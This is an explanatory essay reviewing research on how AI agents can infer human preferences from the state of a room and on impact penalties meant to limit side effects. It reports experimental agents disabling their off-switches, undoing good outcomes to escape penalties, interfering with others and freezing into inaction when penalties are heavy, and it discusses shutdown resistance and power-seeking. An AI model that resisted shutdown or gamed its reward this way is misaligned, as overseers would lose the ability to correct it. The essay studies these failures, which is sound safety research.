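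Even with the wrong time horizon, the robot did no worse than with the task reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this may not hold outside their grid environments, because people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one. If an owner has taken the cupboard doors off to paint them and stacked them in the hall, a robot that treats the present state as the finished result may conclude that the owner wants them there.

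### When the task calls for change

The observed state usually gets the highest possible score under the inferred reward, because the algorithm assumes that Alice was working toward it. A robot that maximized this reward alone would often do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. He finds the method especially well suited to learning what a robot should leave alone, but people will usually have to combine the inferred reward with other information about what they want to get the robot to change anything.

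These sources tend to conflict. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe chores as ways in which people want their homes to be different from how they are now. Alice gives the robot a task because something is not yet as she wants it, while the inferred reward favors leaving things as they are. In the experiments, the robot maximized a sum of the two:

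final reward = inferred reward + λ × task reward

Somebody has to choose λ. If it is too small, the robot does nothing useful, and if it is too large, the robot breaks the vase. Shah and colleagues also tried using the task reward as the algorithm's initial guess about Alice's preferences, which worked about equally well. They point out that the task reward is a poor guess, because what Alice asks for will predictably differ from what she has already arranged.

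A better solution might separate what Alice was trying to do from the rules she followed while doing it. Members of a household pursue different tasks, but they may all avoid breaking vases, so what their behavior has in common could reveal the rules. Without this separation, the robot may keep picking apples when Alice has asked for something else. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what to do.

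### Goods that nobody worked for

The original algorithm relies on a correct model of how the world works and on a handwritten list of features. It needs the model to separate what people did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that doesn't know that weeds grow by themselves might conclude that the gardener planted them. This problem looks solvable, because an AI can learn facts such as how weeds grow. The list of features is a deeper limitation. If it has no feature for injured hedgehogs, the algorithm can't assign them a weight from any evidence about the garden's past.

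The method would miss some goods even with perfect features. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. People want it there, but the air would contain oxygen whatever they wanted. In terms of the vase calculation, both probabilities are 1, so the robot learns nothing from the oxygen's presence. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but think it may become important for more capable AI.

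An impact penalty would handle this case better if it measured the composition of the air, because removing the oxygen would be a large change. Inference could even go wrong in the opposite direction. People add carbon dioxide to the air when they burn fuel, and an algorithm that mistakes a side effect for a goal, as with the batteries, might infer that they wanted the carbon dioxide.

Much of what wild animals need exists without human effort. A hedgehog may nest in leaves that are there only because nobody raked them up. Those leaves are no evidence that anyone cares about hedgehogs. The hedgehog's effort to build a nest doesn't count either, because the algorithm infers only what a human wanted.

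### The state of a room as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of human behavior as choices, including some where nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. Similarly, people who have lived in a room have in effect chosen its present state over other possible states. If a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet looks as if nobody has walked on it, the robot can conclude that people have deliberately kept off the carpet and that it should too.

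In this version, the probability of a state depends on the average reward of the histories that lead to it:

P(state | reward) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the histories ending in that state)

As before, β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. The original algorithm adds up the probabilities of the histories instead, so a state that can arise in many ways is likely even if nobody was aiming for it. Jeon and colleagues describe the two versions as almost the same, but they can give different results. Suppose that Alice has ten equally short routes, only one of which crosses the vase, and that β is 1. Under the original version, the vase has a 90% chance of surviving even if she doesn't care about it, so finding it intact raises the probability that she cares only from 0.50 to about 0.52. The choice version treats "intact" and "broken" as two options, however many routes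 lead to each, which gives 0.66 again. The original is more sensible in this case, since the vase would probably have survived anyway.

The choice version also depends on what the robot believes the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can get an implicit set of options wrong, because nobody observes it. For example, a tenant whose lease forbids painting may have gray walls without liking gray. A robot that assumes the tenant could have painted them will infer a preference for gray, even though the lease ruled out changing the color.

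This approach lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues describe a proxy reward as a choice too, so a robot could multiply the evidence from a designer's reward function by the evidence from the state of the house. This would help with the vase, which Alice forgot to mention but was careful not to break. It would not help a hedgehog in the garden of someone who neither mentions hedgehogs nor avoids them, because both sources would point to a weight of zero.

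### From grids to simulated bodies

Summing over every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner and colleagues replaced the sum with a sample of plausible pasts. Their software, Deep RLSP, works backward from the observed state, alternating between predicting the action someone took and the state in which they took it. It then simulates forward from the past state it reaches, using a simulated person who acts on the software's current guess about the reward.

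The two simulations should match if the software's guess about what Alice wants is right. Suppose it guesses that she wants the vase broken. The backward simulation starts from an intact vase and produces a history in which the vase is intact throughout, but the forward simulation produces one in which Alice breaks it. Because the two histories differ, the software lowers the reward for broken vases and raises it for intact ones.

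The software gets its features from a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct states of the environment. Lindner and colleagues didn't let the software learn the whole reward function from the observed state, because a single state contains too little information. The software might learn a function that gives 1 to that exact state and 0 to every other state, which would be an extreme preference for the status quo.

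The learned features also had gaps. In the earlier grids, the purple door is just a location, and nothing about its appearance marks it as important, so Lindner and colleagues went back to handwritten features there. A network trained to reconstruct what it sees may well lose small details, such as a hedgehog on a lawn.

The main tests used simulated bodies. Given one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, although it sometimes fell over. Simpler methods that tried to keep the body similar to the snapshot did much worse. For running, however, such a method often did better. From one snapshot of the cheetah running backward, it scored about 12,400, close to the 13,400 of a policy trained on the true reward, while Deep RLSP scored about 5,700. Simulating the past therefore doesn't always give better results. It clearly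 did in the battery grid, where the simpler method inferred that nobody should use up batteries.

Two of the limitations make the method less reliable as a safeguard. Deep RLSP looked back at most ten steps, and longer histories made the results worse because errors accumulated in the backward simulation. Many human preferences take much longer than that to noticeably affect the world. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies to optimize the learned balancing and jumping rewards more thoroughly, the behavior got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips. A reward that works under light optimization may therefore fail when a more capable AI optimizes it harder.

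### Snapshots and tidy cupboards

Later work has made this kind of inference possible with much less computation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how people guess someone's goal from a single picture of them in the middle of an activity. Its algorithm traces possible paths backward from the observed position, much as graphics software traces light backward from a camera. It doesn't need a known starting point or a fixed length of history. With ten sampled paths for each possible goal, it did about as well as an earlier method that used more than 300,000, and its guesses matched people's in three studies. But the characters in these problems have a single goal, such as reaching a blue gem, and the algorithm doesn't look for things they were careful to leave alone.

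Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in simulated storage spaces such as pantries, fridges and cabinets, then tested whether software could put further objects where the same person would have put them. A system built on the language model GPT-4, given the current arrangement and five earlier ones by that person, placed 59% of objects correctly. Another GPT-4 system, given one earlier arrangement and no information about the current one, placed 44% correctly. A smaller model given only the current arrangement placed 37% correctly. The systems differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of seeing more arrangements, but they suggest that a single state leaves much about a person's preferences unclear. The best system was also easily misled by objects left somewhere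 by accident, such as a coffee mug in the fridge.

People don't always get the world they want, and a mug in the wrong place is a small example. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot would find it hard to tell how clean he would like it to be. People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an observer who watches someone improve over time. It proves that some methods can recover the learner's preferences under certain assumptions about how the learning goes, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. A robot that has just arrived has less evidence than this observer, because it sees only the results of people's actions.

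Most homes also contain more than one person. Deep RLSP assumes that a single agent produced the observed state, and Lindner and colleagues expect that shared environments will need new algorithms. According to the survey of earlier work in *EgoAsk* (2026), some household robots already learn who owns what by noting who carries it. That could help a robot work out who arranged a shelf. It would help less with a thermostat that two people disagree about, because the setting is mainly evidence of what the person who got their way wants.

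## How do side-effect penalties measure and limit change?

A side-effect penalty needs no evidence of what anyone wants. This is why penalties protected the distant vase in the grids of Shah and colleagues, although nothing Alice did had shown that she cared about it. The designer simply puts a price on change:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight β scales the penalty for that distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices because each can cause a different kind of bad behavior.

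The formula doesn't list forbidden effects, so only the penalty weight, β, separates intended changes from unintended ones. Suppose an omelette is worth 50 points, a detour round a vase loses 1 point, and breaking either an egg or a vase counts as a deviation of 1. With β at 5, the robot breaks the egg and goes round the vase. With β at 0.5, it breaks the vase as well, and with β at 60, it makes no omelette. Any β between 1 and 50 works here, but a designer who hasn't thought of the vase can't calculate that range.

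### A world in which the AI never ran

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped to make even a crude goal safe to give to a very powerful AI. An AI with the goal of making paperclips should make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. They write the AI's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R measures impact and μ is the weight on the penalty. The AI can get close to the maximum value of u without much difficulty, but the penalty has no maximum, so success at the goal can't make up for an enormous impact.

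"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the paper suggests sending the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what is likely to happen if the signal gets through with what is likely if it doesn't.

Everything the AI does will move some atoms, so the comparison needs a coarser description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein propose millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. One version of the penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination V of these measurements:

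R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

A side-effect penalty can track a list of quantities that nobody needs to care about, such as the brightness of the South Pole or the air pressure in Dhaka. The idea is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them, so penalizing those disturbances can also protect things the list leaves out. This is a clever response to the problem of omitted values, but it is designed for catastrophes. It would not protect a hedgehog from injury, because the injury would have no predictable effect on these quantities.

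Using probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI heavily for chance effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because breakfast included apricots rather than biscuits. That vote decides a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, and many other small events could have caused it. Each candidate's chances are about the same whether the AI is on or off, so the penalty stays small.

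Sometimes, however, people want a large effect. A low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having one AI calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical aim, with each acting as though the other were switched off. Each then predicts that the laser will miss, so it treats its own answer as harmless. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other. It also requires people to know in advance which large effect they want.

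### Choosing the baseline

Later researchers turned these proposals into penalties that a program could compute in a small simulated world. The simplest baseline for measuring change is the starting state, the world as the AI found it. Krakovna and colleagues use a simulated sushi restaurant to show how this baseline can cause problems. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who will eat it when it reaches the end. The robot only has to walk to a goal square, but it is penalized if the sushi is eaten, because that changes the starting state. It therefore takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means that the AI prevents a change unrelated to its task.

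The inaction baseline solves this problem by comparing the current world with how it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for the meal. But this baseline causes a different problem called offsetting, in which the AI undoes the good result of its own task to bring the world back to the baseline. Suppose a vase is moving along the belt and will break at the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot keeps getting penalized while the vase is intact. It can collect its reward, then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

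*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The AI compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot may incur a penalty once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

The stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The AI therefore has to simulate two futures, called inaction rollouts: one in which it acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty can apply when the robot puts the vase on the belt.

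The choice of baseline determines what "status quo" means. Turner and colleagues point out that the starting state is a good baseline if the world is already well arranged for the correct goal. The inaction baseline relies instead on the processes under way at the start. The stepwise version relies on processes that keep adapting to what the AI does, including the responses of people nearby. Both inaction baselines assign no penalty to doing nothing, even if the result is bad, whereas the starting-state baseline can penalize an AI for changes that happen while it does nothing. Marklund and colleagues observe that researchers on side effects use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

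### Measuring the distance

To measure deviation, the AI could ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the AI needs, the maximum is over all ways of behaving, and E is the expected value. The discount γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, the number of steps doesn't matter. The unreachability measure is then

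d = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

A serious flaw in this measure is that the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline becomes unreachable. Breaking one vase is enough to do this, so breaking another 99 adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a box that blocks a robot's way. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or to the side, where it can still be moved. But the second push leaves the robot on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting position. Both pushes therefore incur the same penalty, and the robot takes the shorter route, which leaves the box in the corner.

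Relative reachability instead counts how much access the AI has lost to every possible state:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable if the robot does nothing, and distance doesn't matter. If the sideways push puts two of them out of reach and the corner push puts six out of reach, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.6, which gives the robot a reason to choose the sideways push.

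Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact. For each one, the AI estimates Q, the total reward it could expect if it took a certain action now and then devoted itself to that goal. It compares this with the value after doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

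Suppose that if the AI does nothing, three auxiliary goals have values of 10, 8 and 6, for a total of 24. An action that cuts the second from 8 to 2 has a penalty of 6/24, or 0.25. An action that raises it from 8 to 14 has the same penalty, because the formula uses the size of the change, regardless of direction. At a weight of 0.67, either action reduces the AI's reward by about 0.17. If only decreases were penalized, the penalty before weighting would be 0.25 for the first action and zero for the second.

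Turner and colleagues penalize an AI for becoming more capable of achieving goals because this discourages it from preventing its own shutdown. An AI can achieve almost nothing after it is switched off, so preventing shutdown increases its ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty only on decreases would let the AI hide in the factory to avoid correction. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing increases can obstruct desirable changes more than penalizing decreases does. This obstruction does the most harm where the present state most needs improvement.

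Both relative reachability and AUP measure what the AI itself could still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point when it contrasts AUP and a related method with its own rule, which directly restricts harm to a recipient of care. A mower that kills a hedgehog can no longer reach any state in which that animal is alive. This can produce a penalty if the mower's description of the world includes the hedgehog, but the penalty doesn't measure what the hedgehog loses.

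### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure in three small worlds. The robot learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. In this table, "decreases only" means the measure ignores gains, and "undiscounted" means the number of steps doesn't matter.

| Test and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
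| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescued vase: unreachability | Passes | Only if undiscounted | Passes |
| Rescued vase: relative reachability | Passes | Only if undiscounted and decreases only | Passes |
| Rescued vase: attainable utility | Passes | Sometimes, if decreases only | Passes |
| Box: unreachability | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Box: relative reachability, attainable utility | Passes | Passes | Passes |

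The stepwise baseline passed every test when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only decreases also passed every test with the ordinary inaction baseline. This measure doesn't penalize taking a vase off a belt, because the action is reversible, so the robot has no penalty to offset.

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because its penalty was constant and so couldn't influence the robot's behavior. The belt moves whatever the robot does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always 1.

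On a scale from 0 for the undesired behavior to 1 for the best, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. Those tests show whether a penalty introduces bad behavior. Of the three tests, only the box test, where the robot with no penalty scored 0, shows a penalty preventing damage. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned the weight separately for each combination, using a performance score that counted the side effect and was hidden from the robot. A designer who doesn't know what the AI might damage can't calculate such a score.

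Turner and colleagues tested a robot in five grids, each with a different side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A planning version of AUP with the stepwise baseline avoided all five. Changing any one of its main design choices caused at least one failure. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty covered only decreases, it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the vase and off-switch tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with their design choices.

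A version that learned without simulating the future also disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Under a goal that gives 1 point per step, with a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and waiting one step first is worth 249, a difference of only 1. The difference between disabling the switch and being off is 250, but the AI needs to look further ahead to make that comparison.

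Each auxiliary goal in these tests assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state, and none described the side effect in question. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 such goals but found that five were enough. They reason that if success at one goal had little to do with success at another, they would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". But a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals at once, so a few random ones can be enough.

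This is the best evidence so far that a penalty can protect something nobody named. However, only the goals were random, not the description of the world. Each state recorded where the crate was and whether the person was still there, so a random goal could depend on them. The result gives little evidence about changes that the description leaves out.

Even in these worlds, the robot's behavior depended on the penalty's weight. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the robot could earn no reward for any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore 1 before weighting, and the net reward was 1 minus the weight. At the default weight of 0.67, the net reward was 0.33. At any weight above 1, the robot never finished.

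### From dozens of states to billions

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, and simple patterns can become chaotic. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward doesn't account for the fragile green patterns around it. Cells next to the agent stop changing, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. *SafeLife 1.0* suggested that both relative reachability and AUP would need more research before they could work in large worlds like this.

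In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The goal was not designed to protect green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have developed without the agent.

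| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Higher reward with fewer side effects is surprising, because a constraint can't raise the reward of a plan that is already optimal. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have made the task easier to learn. They also compared AUP with a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state. The simpler penalty was better at limiting side effects in some tasks where little moved by itself, but the agent usually earned less reward with it. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty moved erratically and often earned nothing. AUP gives only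 a small penalty for changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving a crate that the agent can put back.

The researchers could not explain all of their results. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, although more goals had helped in the small grids. Side effects tended to increase as the training environments became more varied, but they stayed below those of an agent without a penalty. At five times the usual penalty weight the agent became more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The main comparison also tested agents in the same environments where they had trained. The experiment shows that the method can work at a larger scale, but it does not show when a designer could rely on it.

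Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the hope behind AUP that an agent that can still pursue random goals may also be able to pursue the right one. He formalizes this as a game in which the AI starts without the true objective and learns it from a human later. Keeping options open is valuable because the AI will eventually need one of them. This reasoning is less reassuring for excluded beings, since the human may never mention them. Turner also says he has no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

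### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gave a more principled reason for penalizing lost options. We mind a broken vase partly because we may later want to put flowers in it. Its method therefore rewards the AI for remaining able to do an unknown next task in the same environment. That task is to reach a target state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. If the AI needs n steps to reach it, the task is worth γⁿ.

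Without a baseline, this reward causes interference again. Many future tasks involve the sushi, so the robot takes it away from the person who wants to eat it. The solution is to imagine a second agent that starts from the state that inaction would have produced. The first agent gets credit only when both have reached the target:

value of a future task = γ^max(n, n′)

Here n′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the second agent needs four steps. If the AI needs ten, it gets about 0.90. If it needs two, it gets about 0.96, the same as if it had needed four. The AI therefore loses reward for making a task harder but gains none for making it easier. If the task would have been impossible without the AI's interference, as with tasks that involve the eaten sushi, the AI gets no reward for making it possible.

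Krakovna and colleagues say an AI has an incentive to interfere if it would depart from the baseline behavior even when it has no task. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in worlds without chance. In those worlds, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability, an earlier measure, and so provides a clearer justification for it.

In the experiments, an exact version of the method avoided all interference and side effects in every environment where the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory in the largest, where an agent had to collect three coins without getting three boxes stuck. A neural network that approximated the method averaged about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the method. In the sushi restaurant, the approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.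 A simpler reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required something irreversible, because once the agent could no longer return, the reward couldn't penalize further damage.

The same paper describes a case where offsetting is desirable. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under an inaction baseline that runs from the start, the vase is still intact, so the robot has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline because it handles delayed effects reliably, but it also brings back the problem of the robot returning a rescued vase to the belt.

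In a 2021 paper on the challenges of impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues try to distinguish the two cases. The open door is only a means to the task, so the robot should undo its effects. The intact vase is a consequence of completing the task and often the reason someone wanted the task done. An AI with a causal map of its surroundings could preserve the effects of achieving its goal and undo the others. This approach doesn't cover tasks with no clear end. Continuing to reward the AI after it finishes would also discourage it from undoing its work, but the reward might then outweigh the penalties for later side effects and give the AI a reason to resist shutdown.

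### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every inaction baseline depends on a definition of doing nothing, and Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction isn't always safe. A cleaning robot can usually stop without harm, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline makes this worse because it compares steering with a crash at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that a robot driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would spill it anyway. A better baseline might be to keep following the road, but someone has to define such a baseline for each kind of task.

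The simulated futures have a similar weakness. In a typical inaction rollout, the AI takes one action and then does nothing. If the AI is considering a jump, the calculation therefore leaves out the landing, and a safe jump may look like a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the AI plans to do next instead.

In chaotic environments, even small actions can incur large penalties. If a robot walks across a room and slightly alters the air, the weather some weeks later may be completely different from the weather in the baseline. A penalty that compares the two states will treat the walk as an enormous intervention. The AI will then do nothing, unless the designer lowers the penalty's weight until it acts, which leaves the penalty too weak to protect against real damage. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at prediction, because it can trace more of the consequences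 of each step.

Broader measurements help only partly, because differences in the weather show up in them too. Lindner and colleagues return to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities. If many other disturbances could have changed the weather, the probability of rain may be nearly the same whether or not the robot walks. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had built this into a working penalty.

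Some effects also matter more than others of the same size. The AI at the chemical plant chose the more toxic reaction because its penalty counted only mass. If the same AI discovered a costless way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, an impact penalty would discourage the AI from using it. A hurricane and a change in a light breeze can both result from chaotic processes, but we care much more about avoiding the hurricane.

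AUP can in principle make these distinctions, because a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what matters. But the designer then has to specify what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. I think this is the central difficulty with the method.

Random goals avoid the circularity but don't indicate which effects are good. Lindner and colleagues propose that the AI consult a person when the penalty is high, which would at least let someone approve the carbon removal.

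### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive". More recent work continues to use the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and has the agent imagine how an action would affect the value of various situations. The method penalizes only negative effects, so it carries the risk Turner and colleagues saw in ignoring gains.

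Research on language-model agents often takes a narrower approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that researchers have mostly used evaluations to study the consequences of these agents' actions. Some external systems also check an agent's actions while it runs, and one blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Software tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are only advisory.

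Other researchers penalize specific violations. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the result and a separate penalty for breaking rules along the way, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. This training brought violations close to zero on system-administration and customer-service tasks while keeping success high. On a harder benchmark that the model rarely solved, it cut harmful actions to roughly a sixth. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also penalized a known harm, damage to an absent team's work. It also tested automatic feedback about errors caused by an agent's earlier changes, and the results suggest that such feedback can help agents find safer ways to grant a favor instead of refusing it.

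These penalties are easier to apply than a general measure of change, and they can tell a harmful effect from a harmless one because somebody has already identified the harm. They therefore give up the advantage that made impact penalties attractive for omitted values, which was that nobody had to identify the harm first.

### Setting the weight

Designers have usually found the penalty's weight by trial and error. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warned that a designer could lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no safe range, if even the news that the AI has acted would have large effects.

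*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight while the AI is operating. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened. It then updates the weight λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustments. Suppose α is 0.05 and η is 0.3. A full loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285, and each action without a loss lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 actions without a loss to cancel one full loss, which corresponds to one loss in 20 actions, or 5%.

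The paper proves a limit on the average loss after any number of actions T:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

λ₀ is the initial weight, and λ* is a weight high enough to make the AI always choose the baseline action. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 3, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, which is a much stronger guarantee than tuning can offer.

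The guarantee holds only if the baseline action, besides serving as a point of comparison, never causes a loss. Every other action must also differ from the baseline on at least one of the scores that make up the penalty. If a harmful action gets the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero however heavily the penalty is weighted. The method controls a long-run average, which makes it less suitable for rare catastrophes, where even one loss may be unacceptable.

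The system also has to observe the losses. Delays and random errors in the observations weaken the limit only modestly, but the limit does not cover harms that the loss function leaves out. If a mower's loss function covers only damage to property, running over a hedgehog counts as a safe action, and the weight goes down.

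## Can caution protect a value that the AI cannot represent?

An AI whose objective leaves out hedgehogs may still harm them if they use resources that it could spend on something else. In the mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), optimizing an incomplete objective drives whatever it omits to the lowest possible level, and keeping those things fixed prevents the damage. This is a clear theoretical argument for preserving the status quo, but it works only if the AI can keep something fixed that its objective doesn't mention.

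### Taking from what the objective leaves out

In the model, a person's utility, which serves as the true reward, increases with each of several attributes of the world. Every attribute uses up part of a limited budget. The person gives a robot a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

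If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below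 0, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 6.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After maximizing the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with diversity and well-being fixed | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The total can rise before it falls. If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, it reaches the best possible state, with all four attributes at 5, and then goes past it. Someone who checked early would find the system improving things.

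When diversity and well-being stay at 6, they use 72 of the budget's 100 units, so the system can only divide the other 28 between revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that keeping the omitted attributes fixed works in general. Any change in utility then comes from the attributes in the proxy, so a gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

The proof assumes that the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. If the system kept diversity and well-being fixed but counted revenue ten times as heavily as engagement, it would end with about 5.3 units of revenue and 0.5 of engagement. The total would be 17.8, slightly worse than at the start.

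### How bad the damage can get

In this example, the damage stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe conditions under which the loss has no limit. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the gains elsewhere must eventually stop making up for its decline. Suppose utility is √x + y, x and y can add up to at most 10, and the proxy counts only x. If y can't go below 0, the robot raises x to 10 and utility ends at about 3.2. If y can fall to −90, the robot raises x to 100 and utility drops to −80. If y can fall to −990, utility drops to about −958.

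Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions don't identify the cases where a proxy does harm. They are too weak, because they don't guarantee any damage when the minimum is fairly high. If the content system started at 3, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 12, maximizing the proxy would still raise the total to 14.1. The conditions are also too strong, because they exclude any utility function with a worst possible value, and a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

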